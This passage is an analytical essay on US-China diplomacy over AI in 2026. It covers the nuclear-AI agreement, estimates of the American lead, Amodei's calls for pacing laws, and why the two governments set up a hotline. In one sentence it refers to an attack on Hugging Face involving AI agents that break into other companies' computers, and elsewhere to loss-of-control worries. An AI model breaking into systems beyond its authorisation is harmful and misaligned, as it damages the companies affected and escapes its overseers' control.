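In November 2024, under President Biden, the two governments had already agreed that they should not hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Neither side had much to gain from doing so, because a mistaken launch could destroy both countries whichever of them had the better model. No inspectors check that the promise is kept, but neither country needs them much if it would keep the promise out of self-interest. The agreement shows that the two rivals can agree when relative gains are close to zero, but it is weak evidence that they could agree on a general slowdown.

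### After the summit

On 5 October Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser when the nuclear agreement was made, said at Harvard that the American lead was "six months or so" (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). He attributed the lead largely to chips. He said China makes only about 4 per cent as many as Nvidia, although smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 per cent. If that is right, smuggling and remote access supply most of China's computing power, and closing those routes could lengthen the lead far more than the other estimates of that power imply.

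Sullivan did not think a six-month lead justified neglecting safety. He said perhaps the most important race was to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each side is so intent on winning that neither takes the necessary precautions. He thought China was not ready for an agreement on pacing but expected some kind of diplomacy between the two countries before the period was over. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness and spoke at the same event, called the race "neck and neck" and wanted Washington to build a common set of technologies with its allies.

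Trump travelled to China again later in the autumn, according to *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* by Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia. McFaul argues for a policy between containment and full cooperation, with some contact between American and Chinese AI researchers. Meanwhile, Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Neither change suggests that the summit had slowed anything down.

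In November, Amodei was still asking for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he praised the hotline and wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He called for laws requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators by then. He still thought a pause was infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei gave no argument for his claim that AI would turn out well if everyone did their job.

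These laws would bind American companies, which are one another's closest rivals. Each company might slow down if it knew the others had to, and the US government could require this of them all without China's agreement, at least until the American lead ran out. Trump chose a voluntary accord instead, so the difficulty of trusting China can't entirely explain the reluctance to slow down.

### Why the two governments talked

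The attack on Hugging Face probably explains the subject of the talks, since an incident channel is an obvious response to AI agents that break into other companies' computers. The two governments were already planning to discuss the risks of frontier AI in mid-September, before the summit, according to unnamed sources cited by NDTV. Chen's article suggests that Chinese security officials had their own reasons to worry about hacking, though Trump was publicly dismissing the fears at the time. The existing talks between the US Treasury and economic planners in Beijing dealt with financial stability and misuse by malign actors, according to The Korea Times. That agenda does not include the loss of control that worries Amodei.

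Trade explains the timing better. The White House announced the hotline in a fact sheet about a "fair and reciprocal relationship with China", the kind of language it uses for tariffs, while trade negotiations continued. Treasury is also an odd department to lead talks about rogue AI, unless the talks are part of a wider economic bargain. A hotline is easy to set up and gives two leaders something to announce. This doesn't prove that the AI talks were only for show, since governments often use a summit to settle things that officials have wanted for months.

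There is less evidence that the narrow lead brought Washington into the talks. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in September, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had alarmed American officials in July. But K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's ranking soon after its release to ninth by mid-September, so the lead looked safer at the time of the summit than it had two months earlier. Trump also gave the lead as his reason for refusing to slow down. If fear of losing it had driven the talks, American negotiators would probably have sought limits on Chinese models, but the two governments announced a hotline.
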